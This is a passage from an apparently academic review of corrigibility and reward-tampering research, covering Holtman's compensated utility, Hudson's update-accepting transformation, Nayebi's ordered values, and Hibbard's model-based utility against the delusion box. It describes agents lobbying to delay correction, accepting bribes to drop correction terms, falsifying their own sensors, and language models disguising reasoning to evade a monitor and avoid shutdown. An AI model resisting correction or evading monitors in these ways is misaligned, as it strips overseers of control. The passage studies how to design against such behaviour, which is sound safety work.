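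*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a more general version of this danger. An agent that can change what it can represent, how it learns, or which edits it accepts may keep performing well in the short term while later corrections lose their effect. A check on whether the agent's goal has changed could miss this.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) generalizes from the 2016 and 2019 papers to argue that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify the human process that enforces its goal whenever that process stands in its way. This seems right for realistic agents, but it goes too far as a claim about agents in general. The 2019 analysis uses causal diagrams that can rule out an incentive but never establish one, and under the stated conditions it does rule one out for agents that ignore later changes to their goals.

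### Making the agent unsure of its goal

One approach is to give the agent a goal it has to learn about. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, such an agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Corrections therefore help the agent pursue the goal it already has. In the paper's grid world, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible. A variant of this agent optimizes the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user.

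These agents still have an incentive to get more information, and the paper warns that one might forcefully interrogate the user. They may also ignore a real correction if they judge it uninformative. That judgment depends on a rule linking what users do to what they want, and an agent that learns the goal directly can't check this rule against experience, a difficulty Hay noticed. The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, works on the same principle, since the agent accepts shutdown because it treats the request as evidence that stopping is best. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this works only if the agent is already trying to maximize the human's utility, and that getting an agent to do so is itself an open problem.

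### Holtman's compensation

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) keeps the realistic agent and changes its reward function so that it loses nothing by being corrected. At each step in a simulated car factory, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step six. But the agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

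The unmodified agent obeys the button after someone presses it. Before then, it lobbies for delay, and with enough lobbying power it postpones the press past the end of the simulation. Adjusting the rewards by hand is delicate. In one set of runs, the agent lobbied for delay when electric cars were worth 1.5 after the press, did not lobby when they were worth 2, and lobbied for an earlier press when they were worth 2.5.

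Holtman, building on work by Stuart Armstrong, has the agent calculate the right balance itself when the button is pressed. At that moment it receives a one-time correction:

$$f_c = V_{\text{old goal}} - V_{\text{new goal}}$$

The first term is what the agent could have expected under the old goal if nobody had pressed the button. The second is what it can expect under the new goal, measured by the new goal. After a press, the value of the new goal plus the correction therefore equals the value of the old goal. If the robot expected 0.8 under its old U and expects 0.3 under the new one, the correction is 0.5 and accepting is worth 0.8. Disabling the receiver is still worth 0.75, so the robot leaves it on. It has no reason to provoke the update either. Once the robot has received the correction, its later actions can't change that amount, so it pursues the new goal.

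In the simulations, the corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown. As the 2016 theorem predicts, it also refused to replace its reward function with one that would change its behavior. So the agent's wish to preserve its reward function now protects the part of that function that makes it accept correction.

Until someone presses the button, the agent plans roughly as if nobody ever will, which has odd side effects. It will spend step six upgrading the petrol line, even though it will never use the upgrade. It also won't give up a single petrol car to protect the equipment it will need for electric ones. Holtman fixes the second problem by adding a large penalty for letting the new goal become unachievable.

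Holtman describes other failures. An "Unstoppable Weasel" that chews through the agent's wiring defeats any design. A "Bribal Cat" offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then it starts lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but it also invites extortion and may lead the agent to devote many resources to guarding against giant meteorites. The theorems about goal preservation leave out such cases. A realistic agent keeps its utility function only while doing so is the best way to score well by that function, and a large enough bribe can make changing it the better option.

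Holtman excludes such cases in his proof by assuming that the agent always has an optimal action that leaves its reward function unchanged, and that it takes this action. He also assumes that the rest of the world does not react to which reward function the agent contains, but a more complex version of the proof in an appendix drops this assumption. The simulated agent has perfect knowledge and does not learn.

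### Goals that accept updates

Hudson criticizes Holtman's approach for struggling when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, and proposes a transformation that applies to almost any goal. The designers first give the agent a free way to refuse updates. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to pay for other ways of blocking them. They then replace its goal with a new one that scores each action as if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus δ for accepting:

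$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \;\text{ if the agent accepts updates}$$

Q is the long-run value of the action under the original goal. The new goal looks only at this number for the present action, so the agent has no stake in which goal it has later. With the robot's figures, and assuming that the designers are sure to send the update, the scores are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
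|---|---|---|
| Clean at once, refuse the update | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disable the receiver, then clean, refusing updates | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Disable the receiver, then clean, accepting updates | 0.75 | 0.75 + δ |
| Clean at once, accept the update | 0.1 | 0.8 + δ |

The agent's best choice is now to clean at once and accept the update. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original one places no value on the agent's having a particular goal. The transformation also doesn't reduce performance before an update signal arrives, provided that the goal an agent holds does not itself affect the results of its actions. The result is elegant, but the designers must give the agent a working veto over its own updates and rely on the bonus to keep the agent from using it. Hudson also notes that the scheme doesn't discourage ways of blocking updates that have no downside for the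 agent, so interfering with the update channel must have at least a slight downside.

In Hudson's preliminary experiments, the transformation produced the intended behaviour in grid worlds. In language models, putting a version of it in the prompt sharply reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. But a prompt only describes a goal to a model, so this is weak evidence of how an agent built to have that goal would behave.

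*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with an impossibility result. Nayebi concludes that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximizes can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero forever, rewire its rewards to a constant more than twice the normal maximum, and reach catastrophic states that still give a positive reward. Holtman claims to satisfy the same requirements with a single reward function. The two results are compatible because Holtman's proof is limited to favourable worlds and his agent would judge the rewired rewards by its current function, whereas Nayebi's agent counts them at face value, as a hedonistic agent would. Both kinds of agent still have the problem of preferring a positive reward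 to shutdown.

Nayebi's remedy is a utility function with five parts in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and only then doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. In a one-round game with an off switch, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait for the human's decision. Another theorem gives a weaker guarantee for many rounds and for agents that create other agents, with a bounded chance of failure if the five parts are learned with small errors. The order of priority protects the human's control only while the agent keeps that utility function. Nayebi shows that if an attacker can alter the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number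 of steps remain feasible.

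## How does utility over a world model discourage false observations?

An agent can keep its utility function as its designers wrote it and still get high utility by giving itself false observations. Current-utility evaluation removes the incentive to change the function but doesn't protect the function's inputs. If utility depends only on observations the agent can control, the agent has no reason to prefer true observations to false ones. Hibbard proposes computing utility from the hidden state of the world, which the agent infers from its actions and observations. His two worked examples support the design, but the general explanation he draws from them applies to fewer goals than he suggests.

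### A fixed goal over observations

Ring and Orseau analyse a goal-seeking agent that has no reward signal. Its utility function is fixed and depends only on its observations. It returns 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it.

The agent can work toward the goal honestly, or it can program the delusion box to feed it observations that satisfy the goal. Let n be the length of the shortest such string of observations, L the number of steps that honest work takes, and P the agent's probability that the box exists. The two options are then worth

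$$\text{Using the box: at least } P \times 2^{-n} \qquad\qquad \text{Honest work: } 2^{-L}$$

The box is the better choice once P exceeds 2^(n−L). If 3 observations are enough and honest work takes 10 steps, the threshold is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. For a reward maximizer, the corresponding threshold was never below one half. The goal-seeking agent's threshold is so low because the box saves seven steps, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. The threshold is this low even though the calculation assumes that honest work is certain to succeed.

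The robot in the dirty room has the same kind of incentive if its goal is a camera reading of "clean". It tapes the camera because that is the surer way to get the reading. Ring and Orseau add that a goal-seeking agent generally blinds itself because it has to replace the observations themselves, while a reward maximizer can falsify its reward and let the rest of the observation through.

Only one of the four kinds of agent in Ring and Orseau's paper avoids constant use of the box. It seeks knowledge, which it gains from observations it could not predict, and a program it wrote itself would produce few of those. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialized, whereas designers need a method that works for many goals. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015),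 he adds that such an agent might still do harmful things to gain knowledge, such as taking resources from people.

### From history to model to utility

Hibbard got the idea from introspection. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He used his mental model of the house, built from past observations, to judge that they were reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make his model of them inaccurate.

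In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his world model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and family. But this example illustrates current-utility evaluation, since the drug would change his motives and he judges that change by his current motives. The dog example better illustrates what a world model adds.

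In Hibbard's design, the agent first chooses the most probable model of its history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\; 2^{-|q|}$$

Here q is a candidate model, written as a program that can make random choices, and |q| is its length in bits. P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program three bits longer would have to make the same history more than eight times as probable to replace it.

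AIXI, by contrast, keeps every program that fits the past. Hibbard points out that using a single model does not affect Ring and Orseau's arguments, so an agent that did only this and kept a goal over observations would still use the box. The protection has to come from the way the agent then computes utility:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)$$

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. The function u_q scores each z together with the actions and observations in h. The agent averages these scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that z.

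Hay's 2005 formula also averaged utility over the possible effects given the history. Dewey put the inference from readings to outcomes inside U, which left the designer to get it right. Hibbard's agent learns much of that inference, because a good model of its observations has to include how they depend on the hidden state and on its own actions. Suppose the robot has learned that a taped camera reads "clean" whatever the room is like. A "clean" reading through the tape then doesn't change its estimate of the room, and since nobody has cleaned, the history scores 0. This score follows from the learned model, so the designer doesn't have to build it into U as Dewey's approach required.

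Designers still have to specify, before the model exists, which part of it will represent a clean room. Hibbard's examples avoid this binding problem by using descriptions that pick out exactly one variable.

No known algorithm finds the best model in the first formula, but an agent can restrict its search to a finite set of programs and settle for a good model. Hibbard proves that utility is then computable in finite time if the model belongs to one of two standard finite types and the procedure that matches descriptions to the model always halts. This makes the design closer than AIXI to something people could build, though Hibbard says even approximations would need too much computing power for real-world agents.

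### Why the agent's own actions have to count

A robot that cleans successfully and a robot that tapes its camera both see "clean". Only their actions differ, so a utility function that ignores actions must give both histories the same score. Hibbard's agent uses its actions to learn its model and infer the hidden states, and u_q may also depend on them. He argues that an agent that ignored its actions could not account for its inability to observe the world when comparing possible futures. He therefore expects agents whose utility functions exclude actions to delude themselves, including Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer and goal-seeking agent.

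The agent also has to learn what its actions do to its sensors. Hibbard first gives it a training utility function that makes it explore, then switches it to its permanent, model-based function. His 2015 book suggests that the knowledge-seeking function could be used for training. The switch can happen at a time step the designers choose or once the agent's predictions are accurate enough. The agent may well experiment with the delusion box during training, and in Hibbard's examples it learns from those experiments that the box produces false readings.

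### Matching a variable the agent cannot see

The first of Hibbard's examples is a tiny world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. (The r here is not a reward.) They change at every step according to these rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_t &= r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \;\text{ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise}\\
r_t &= s_{t-1}\\
v_t &= r_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

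The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". Unless the 1% chance occurs and flips s, the variables go through a cycle of seven stages:

| Stage | s (visible) | r (never visible) | v (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A flip usually moves the world to a different stage of the cycle. From stage 7, it sets all three variables to 0, where they stay until another flip.

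The agent has two sensors, which normally show s and v. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that disconnects both sensors from the world and makes them show whatever values the agent chooses. At every step, the agent guesses 0 or 1. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. Neither the guess nor the switch affects s, r or v.

Hibbard first argues that the agent will very likely learn the right model. The visible values follow a cycle of seven stages, but two sensors have only four combinations of values, so the sensors alone cannot account for the cycle. The agent can also overwrite its sensors for a few steps and then reconnect them. The readings usually resume at the stage they would have reached anyway, so the cycle must continue somewhere other than in the sensors. The shortest explanation has three hidden variables.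 Hibbard used a computer to test all 729 rule sets with one two-input operation and two simple copies, running each from both starting values of r. Only the correct rules reproduced the cycle.

This part is an argument, not a proof, because the flips might by coincidence happen mostly when the agent guesses 1, for example, and the agent might then wrongly conclude that its guesses cause them. A longer training period makes such mistakes less likely.

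Once the agent has the right model, the description in its utility function matches r. The utility of a history is then the probability that the latest guess is right:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} P(r_t = 1 \mid h) & \text{if the guess is 1}\\ P(r_t = 0 \mid h) & \text{if the guess is 0}\end{cases}$$

An agent with no information about r scores 0.5 whatever it guesses. To do better, it needs one of these probabilities to be close to 1, which requires seeing s and v. Hibbard states in Proposition 3 that the agent will therefore never use the switch to overwrite its sensors. The agent's model predicts that overwriting them would make later guesses less accurate, and false readings bring no offsetting benefit because the utility function does not include them.

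In his book, Hibbard gives the accuracy of the guesses as 0.99 if the agent watches and 0.5 if it does not. The first figure should be 1, because the hidden variable r always equals the previous value of s, which a watching agent has seen by the time it guesses. The figure of 0.99 is correct for predicting the *next* value of s. This mistake doesn't affect the proposition, since it only makes watching look slightly worse than it is.

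An agent that has just stopped looking can still predict the cycle from memory, but each unseen step brings another 1% chance of a flip. The chance of no flip in 20 steps is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The rules also determine how often the agent's prediction of s, which it needs for its guess about r one step later, will be correct:

| Steps without looking | Chance that no flip has occurred | Chance that the prediction of s is right |
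|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The prediction can be right even when the cycle has been disturbed, because many flips don't affect the value in question and two flips can cancel out. Over time its accuracy still falls towards 0.5. Even one unseen step lowers the expected score of a later guess from 1 to 0.99. This penalty is small, but it is enough to keep the agent from touching the switch because doing so has no offsetting benefit.

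### Predicting a variable the agent can see

In Hibbard's other example, the agent observes the variable that its utility depends on. This may be a harder test than the goal about r, because the agent never observes r and so has no reading of it to falsify. The variable s keeps its value for four steps, and then the world sets it to 0 or 1 at random. One sensor shows s, and the agent can again disconnect the sensor and choose its reading. Utility is 1 if the agent's previous guess equals the present value of s.

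If the agent watches, it knows what comes next on three steps out of four and has to guess blindly on the other, so its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor permanently, it loses track of s and its long-run average falls to 0.5.

By contrast, an agent whose utility depends on the sensor reading instead of on s can make a guess and then set the sensor to agree with it.

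| Utility is 1 if the guess equals | Average score if the agent watches | Average score if it overwrites the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |

As long as both agents only watch, they make the same guesses and get the same score, so no test under those conditions would distinguish them. They differ only in how they value control of the sensor. Ring and Orseau had similarly concluded that an agent that tries to predict its own observations would program the box to produce a predictable sequence, because a simple program is easier to predict than the world. Hibbard's agent also makes predictions, but it can't make them come true by changing its sensor.

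The figure of 0.875 applies when the agent sees the latest value of s before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's general framework, the agent acts first and then receives that step's observation, so it would have to predict two steps ahead. Its average score would then be 0.75, still well above 0.5.

A more serious qualification is that the agent doesn't need to look all the time. Once it knows the four-step cycle, it can learn the value of s for the whole cycle from one look after each random change. It could overwrite its sensor on the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard compares only constant watching with constant overwriting, so his calculation shows that the agent will not blind itself permanently, but not that it will always keep its sensor connected.

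### Do agents always need sharper estimates?

Hibbard gives a general reason why agents of this kind do not delude themselves. To maximize utility, they need to "sharpen the probabilities" of the hidden states, so they have to keep observing. This is true in both examples, where the agent scores by matching a hidden variable, but not for every utility function over a world model.

Suppose the robot has cleaned once, so the probability that the room is clean is 0.8. Under a matching goal, it gets 1 for correctly stating whether the room is clean. If it says "clean" without looking, it expects 0.8. If it looks first, it is always right and gets 1, so looking raises its expected utility by 0.2. But if utility is the probability that the room is clean, the robot expects 0.8 without looking. If it looks, it finds the room clean with probability 0.8 and dirty with probability 0.2, so looking makes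 its estimate more accurate but leaves its expected utility at 0.8.

Researchers deliberately use matching goals in active perception, where an agent chooses what to observe to reduce its uncertainty. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems such as a network of surveillance cameras that can use only a few cameras at a time. In one of the frameworks it covers, the agent predicts the hidden state at each step and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. This reward has the same form as the utility in Hibbard's seven-stage example. It makes information valuable for its own sake, for problems where the agent needs to know which state it is in but doesn't prefer one state to another.

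Most tasks are different, because people want an agent to bring about a particular state. Satsangi and colleagues say that in a typical problem of acting under uncertainty, reducing the uncertainty is only a means to an end. Their example is a robot that checks its location to help it decide how to reach its destination.

*Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) contrasts ordinary rewards, whose expected value is linear in the agent's belief, with rewards for information, whose expected value is not. The belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the hidden states. If a linear reward is worth 0 at a belief of 0 and 1 at a belief of 1, it is worth 0.8 at a belief of 0.8. Learning the answer moves the belief to 0 or 1, but its average over the possible answers is still 0.8.

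An observation is useful when the agent can still act on it. For any fixed plan, the expected reward is linear in the belief, but an agent with several plans can choose the best one for each belief. This makes the value convex in the belief, a property that *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses to train agents. Because of convexity, the average value after learning something is never lower than the value of acting without it, and it is higher if the best plan depends on what the agent learns.

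Suppose the robot can clean a second time, which lowers its utility by 0.05. A second cleaning makes a dirty room clean with probability 0.8 and leaves a clean room clean.

| What the robot does after cleaning once | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Tapes over the camera and stops | 0.80 |
| Leaves the camera clear and stops | 0.80 |
| Cleans again without looking | 0.91 |
| Looks, and cleans again only if the room is dirty | 0.95 |

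Looking raises the robot's expected utility by 0.04 here, because it saves the robot from cleaning a room that is already clean. If a second cleaning did not reduce utility, the robot could always clean twice and expect 0.96 with or without a working camera. If it had no time to clean again, it would be indifferent between taping over the camera and leaving it clear, as the first two rows show.

The robot's reason not to deceive itself is simpler than the one Hibbard gives. A false reading does not make the room cleaner, and the robot's model takes the tape into account. As long as the agent keeps the same model, the average of its possible later estimates equals its present estimate, so it can't expect to raise that estimate by choosing what to observe. False observations therefore have no benefit for either kind of goal. Hibbard treats the additional benefit of true observations as the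 general rule, but it depends on whether the agent has a use for them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* supports this version of the argument by showing that if an observation can affect the agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. A camera reading affects the state of the room only through what the robot does next, so the robot might have a reason to clean the lens or turn on a light, but it has no reason to put up a picture. The result does not guarantee that the robot will look at the room at all.

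### What the examples leave open

Hibbard states in his abstract that he argues "via two examples", and he lists the lack of a proof for any broad class of agents as a limitation. The 2021 paper on reward tampering makes the same criticism, that he solves the delusion box problem only in specific cases. In both examples, the agent has to match a variable that changes at random and that it cannot affect, which is a different kind of goal from cleaning rooms or looking after people.

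Hibbard also acknowledges that the value of observation disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned an accurate model. If s never flipped in the seven-stage example, an agent that knew its place in the cycle could predict r forever. It would score 1 whether or not it overwrote its sensors, and Proposition 3 would no longer hold. The agent would have no reason to use the box, but any small drawback to observing, such as the power a camera uses, would make it stop observing.

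He replied in 2015 that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. That answers the extreme case, but randomness somewhere in the universe does not make every observation worth having. The agent with the four-step cycle, for example, lives in a random world but learns nothing from three out of four observations. The value of an observation depends on whether the variables in the utility function are uncertain, and whether the agent would act differently if it knew more about them.

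The argument also requires the model to be accurate about the sensors. Hibbard accepts this but considers other failures more pressing, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. But if the robot's model represents the picture taped over the lens as part of the room, the robot will infer from the reading that the room is clean, and taping will again score higher than cleaning.

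## Should utility depend on observations, histories, beliefs or the world itself?

Hibbard's agent assigns utility to the hidden states of a learned model. Since it can't observe those states, it averages over them, and the result depends only on the interaction history. An agent can also determine its past rewards from its history. Received reward, Dewey's U and Hibbard's model-based utility are therefore all functions of the history, but they calculate different things from it. Other designs base utility on the agent's beliefs or on the program that generates the world, but averaging usually makes that utility a function of the history too.

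### From hidden states back to histories

For a complete history h, received reward and model-based utility are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Received reward:}\quad & U(h) = r_1 + \cdots + r_m\\
\text{Model-based utility:}\quad & U(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)
\end{aligned}$$

Summing over the hidden states z removes them, and a fixed rule derives the model λ(h) from h, so anyone with the history and the designer's specification can calculate the score. Hibbard defines utility for a single step, but the discounted sum over steps is still a function of the complete history. Conversely, any function U(h) of the history becomes a model-based utility function if u_q ignores z and returns U(h).

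Suppose the robot has three possible histories that all end with the reading "clean". In the first it cleaned and then looked, in the second it only taped the camera, and in the third it cleaned, then taped the camera before looking. A reward for the final reading gives each history 1, while model-based utility gives them 1, 0 and 0.8. A designer who somehow knew the model-based values could put them in a lookup table and give it to Dewey's agent as U. That agent would act as Hibbard's does, although its utility function would contain no model of the room.

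Hibbard blamed the trouble with reward maximizers on utility functions defined over observations. He is right about a function that takes only the latest reading as input, because it gives all three histories the same utility. But received reward is also a function of the history, so defining utility over histories is not enough to make an agent safe. Safety has to come from the particular function or from the method that produces it, which in Hibbard's design relies on a learned model.

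*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proves that a good history-based reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. In the paper's example, an agent sees only four tiles of a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the most reward by faking four diamonds and then walking to the goal area. A history-based reward function can prevent this by giving reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which is the policy that moves the real diamond.

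The proof uses the same trick as Dewey's draft, which represented any agent as a utility maximizer by rewarding the actions it would have taken anyway. The paper concedes that such a function has little practical use, since a designer who knows the right policy could program it directly. A useful function has to identify when a task is finished, while the agent works out how to finish it.

### What an agent can value

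*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what their utility functions take as input. It draws a boundary between agent and environment, which gives four possible inputs: states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states and its actions. A paperclip maximizer values states of the environment, while an agent that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality values observations. Histories combine actions with observations, and beliefs are internal states.

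The essay distinguishes two kinds of wireheading agent. One values its internal states and may put wires in its own head. The other values its observations and builds a virtual reality, but typically has no reason to alter its internal states. An agent that values only its actions fits neither description, and the essay takes this as a sign that "wireheading" is a confused concept.

Behaviour rarely reveals which input an agent's utility function takes. In the essay's example, Alice cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. But a utility function over observations could produce the same refusal if it scored the observation of entering the simulation very low. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose environment is a single switch that it always flips. That agent can't be maximizing a preference for one position of the switch. In most cases, though, one can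 only prefer the simpler description, which for Alice is that she values the world.

This agrees with the reduction to histories. The claim that an agent values the world is about how the agent arrives at its scores, so checking it requires looking inside the agent. The essay adds that training an agent to get high reward does not determine its type either, because agents of several types may do equally well in training.

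### Heinisch's AIXI with a utility function

Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, keeps AIXI's planning and prior but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} U(a_1o_1 \ldots a_mo_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1..o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here q(a₁..aₘ) is the output of the program q given those actions. Unlike Dewey's rule, this one keeps AIXI's alternating sums and maxima, so the agent assumes it will choose well later.

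Heinisch's example is an agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever agent could threaten Bob, deceive him or find someone to replace him. Heinisch wants to tie the agent to "actual patterns in the environment" instead, and calls this approach both strictly harder and strictly safer than using rewards. It is harder because the designer has to know the function in advance. The argument that it is safer rests on the fact that a utility function can always reproduce a reward, by adding up the rewards in the history. But this shows only that the best utility function is at least as good as the best reward, which guarantees nothing about the function a designer actually writes.

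Heinisch also considers what happens if the utility function may change, and describes three agents:

- The first uses its present function and acts as if it will always have it.
- The second adds up the utility it will experience at each step, by whatever function it has then.
- The third uses only the function it will have at the end.

The test is an offer of maximal utility forever in exchange for becoming a simpleton that always takes the same action. The third agent accepts, and the second accepts if the gain outweighs what it would lose now according to its present utility function. Heinisch finds the first agent inconsistent because it plans for opportunities it will predictably not take, and settles on the second but invites readers to find its flaws.

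One reader proposed a fourth agent, which judges outcomes by its present utility function but predicts that it will later choose by a different one. Suppose an agent sends A or B twice, and its present function values AA at 10, AB at −1, BA at 0 and BB at 1. After the first choice, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the swap sends A first and expects 10, but after the swap it sends B and ends up with −1 by its original function. The fourth agent foresees this, sends B twice and gets 1. It is the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues later analysed, while Heinisch's preferred agent is close to their hedonistic one. A utility function over complete histories therefore doesn't protect an agent unless the agent evaluates futures by its current utility function.

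### Rewards computed from beliefs

A planning agent often compresses its history into a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for the hidden states. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes Hibbard's proposal as feeding this belief state into the reward function. The paper points out that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a history-based reward function could capture any task that a belief-based one can. Belief states are convenient because they are shorter than histories and already contain everything the agent uses to plan.

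This agent's utility depends on its own beliefs, but it can avoid wireheading by evaluating futures with its present predictive model. Suppose the robot could rewire itself to believe that the room is clean. Its present model predicts that the room would still be dirty, so the robot gives the rewiring a score of 0. This applies current-utility evaluation to the model as well as to the utility function.

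The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a second might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function takes the first number as the probability of "clean", switching to the second model makes it reward a dirty room. An agent that plans for such switches may therefore try to preserve its old model, even if the new one predicts better. If an agent instead assumes that its current model will keep choosing its actions, it has no incentive to influence later models, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

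Even then, the agent might look for beliefs that the reward function misreads. The paper also warns that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the task only if some possible observation would reveal how the task is going. This condition holds in the diamond grid because the agent can clear its view again by trying to add a fifth fake diamond. If the robot glued the tape on permanently and had no other sensor, its model could predict every later reading perfectly without keeping track of the room.

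### Utility over the program that generates the world

Alex Mennen proposed in 2012 that utility should depend on the environment itself, a suggestion that Wyeth and Hutter list among the earlier alternatives to AIXI's reward. In AIXI's theory, the environment program q and the agent's actions determine everything that happens, including what the agent never sees. Mennen therefore moves the utility function inside the sum over programs:

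$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1..o_m} U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

If the robot tapes over its camera, a program that simulates the room outputs "clean" even though the simulated room is dirty. U can give that program a score of 0 based on the simulated room, without any rule about cameras or tape. But U has to identify a room inside any program, however the program is written, and evaluate whether that room is clean.

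This utility reduces to a function of the history as well:

$$U(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

A difficulty arises in the average when two programs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of actions but differ internally. No observation can distinguish them, so their relative weights never change. If one program is two bits shorter than the other, it always counts four times as much. If U scores the two programs differently, the agent's choice may depend on which is shorter in a particular programming language.

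### Kosoy's imperceptible rewards

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, examines an extreme case of this difficulty. An agent gets a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad state, but always observes the same thing. Under one hypothesis, the first of its two actions leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. Under the other hypothesis, the effects are reversed. If the agent considers both hypotheses equally likely, every plan has an expected reward of one half per step, and the agent can never learn which hypothesis is true.

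With a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting state worth one half, an agent that knew the right hypothesis would expect a total discounted reward of 9.5, compared with 5 for the ignorant agent. The difference is the ignorant agent's regret. Replacing a hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as the reduction does, leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged, so it doesn't affect which action is best. But the reward is then one half whatever any agent does, which hides the regret and can conceal whether the agent will ever learn to do well.

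Kosoy's remedy is to assign rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state gives the probability of every sequence of observations for every way the agent might act. If two hidden states would produce the same probabilities of observations whatever the agent did, they are the same instrumental state and must get the same reward. The reward function also has to be continuous and affine. Affine means that a fifty-fifty mixture of two instrumental states gets the average of their rewards, since the agent couldn't distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between them.

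Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions if and only if the agent could measure the reward by experiment, following a procedure that is certain to end and then scoring the result so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the procedure began. One of Kosoy's examples is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see everything except its reward, which it can find out by weighing a ball.

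The experiment may itself do harm. In another example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows it the result, but also sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to learn from occasional looks and then keep the shutter closed. For finite worlds whose states the agent can see, Kosoy shows that average regret shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, provided that every mistake is reversible and the experiment ends within a bounded expected time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) also drops the assumption that an agent can always observe its reward.

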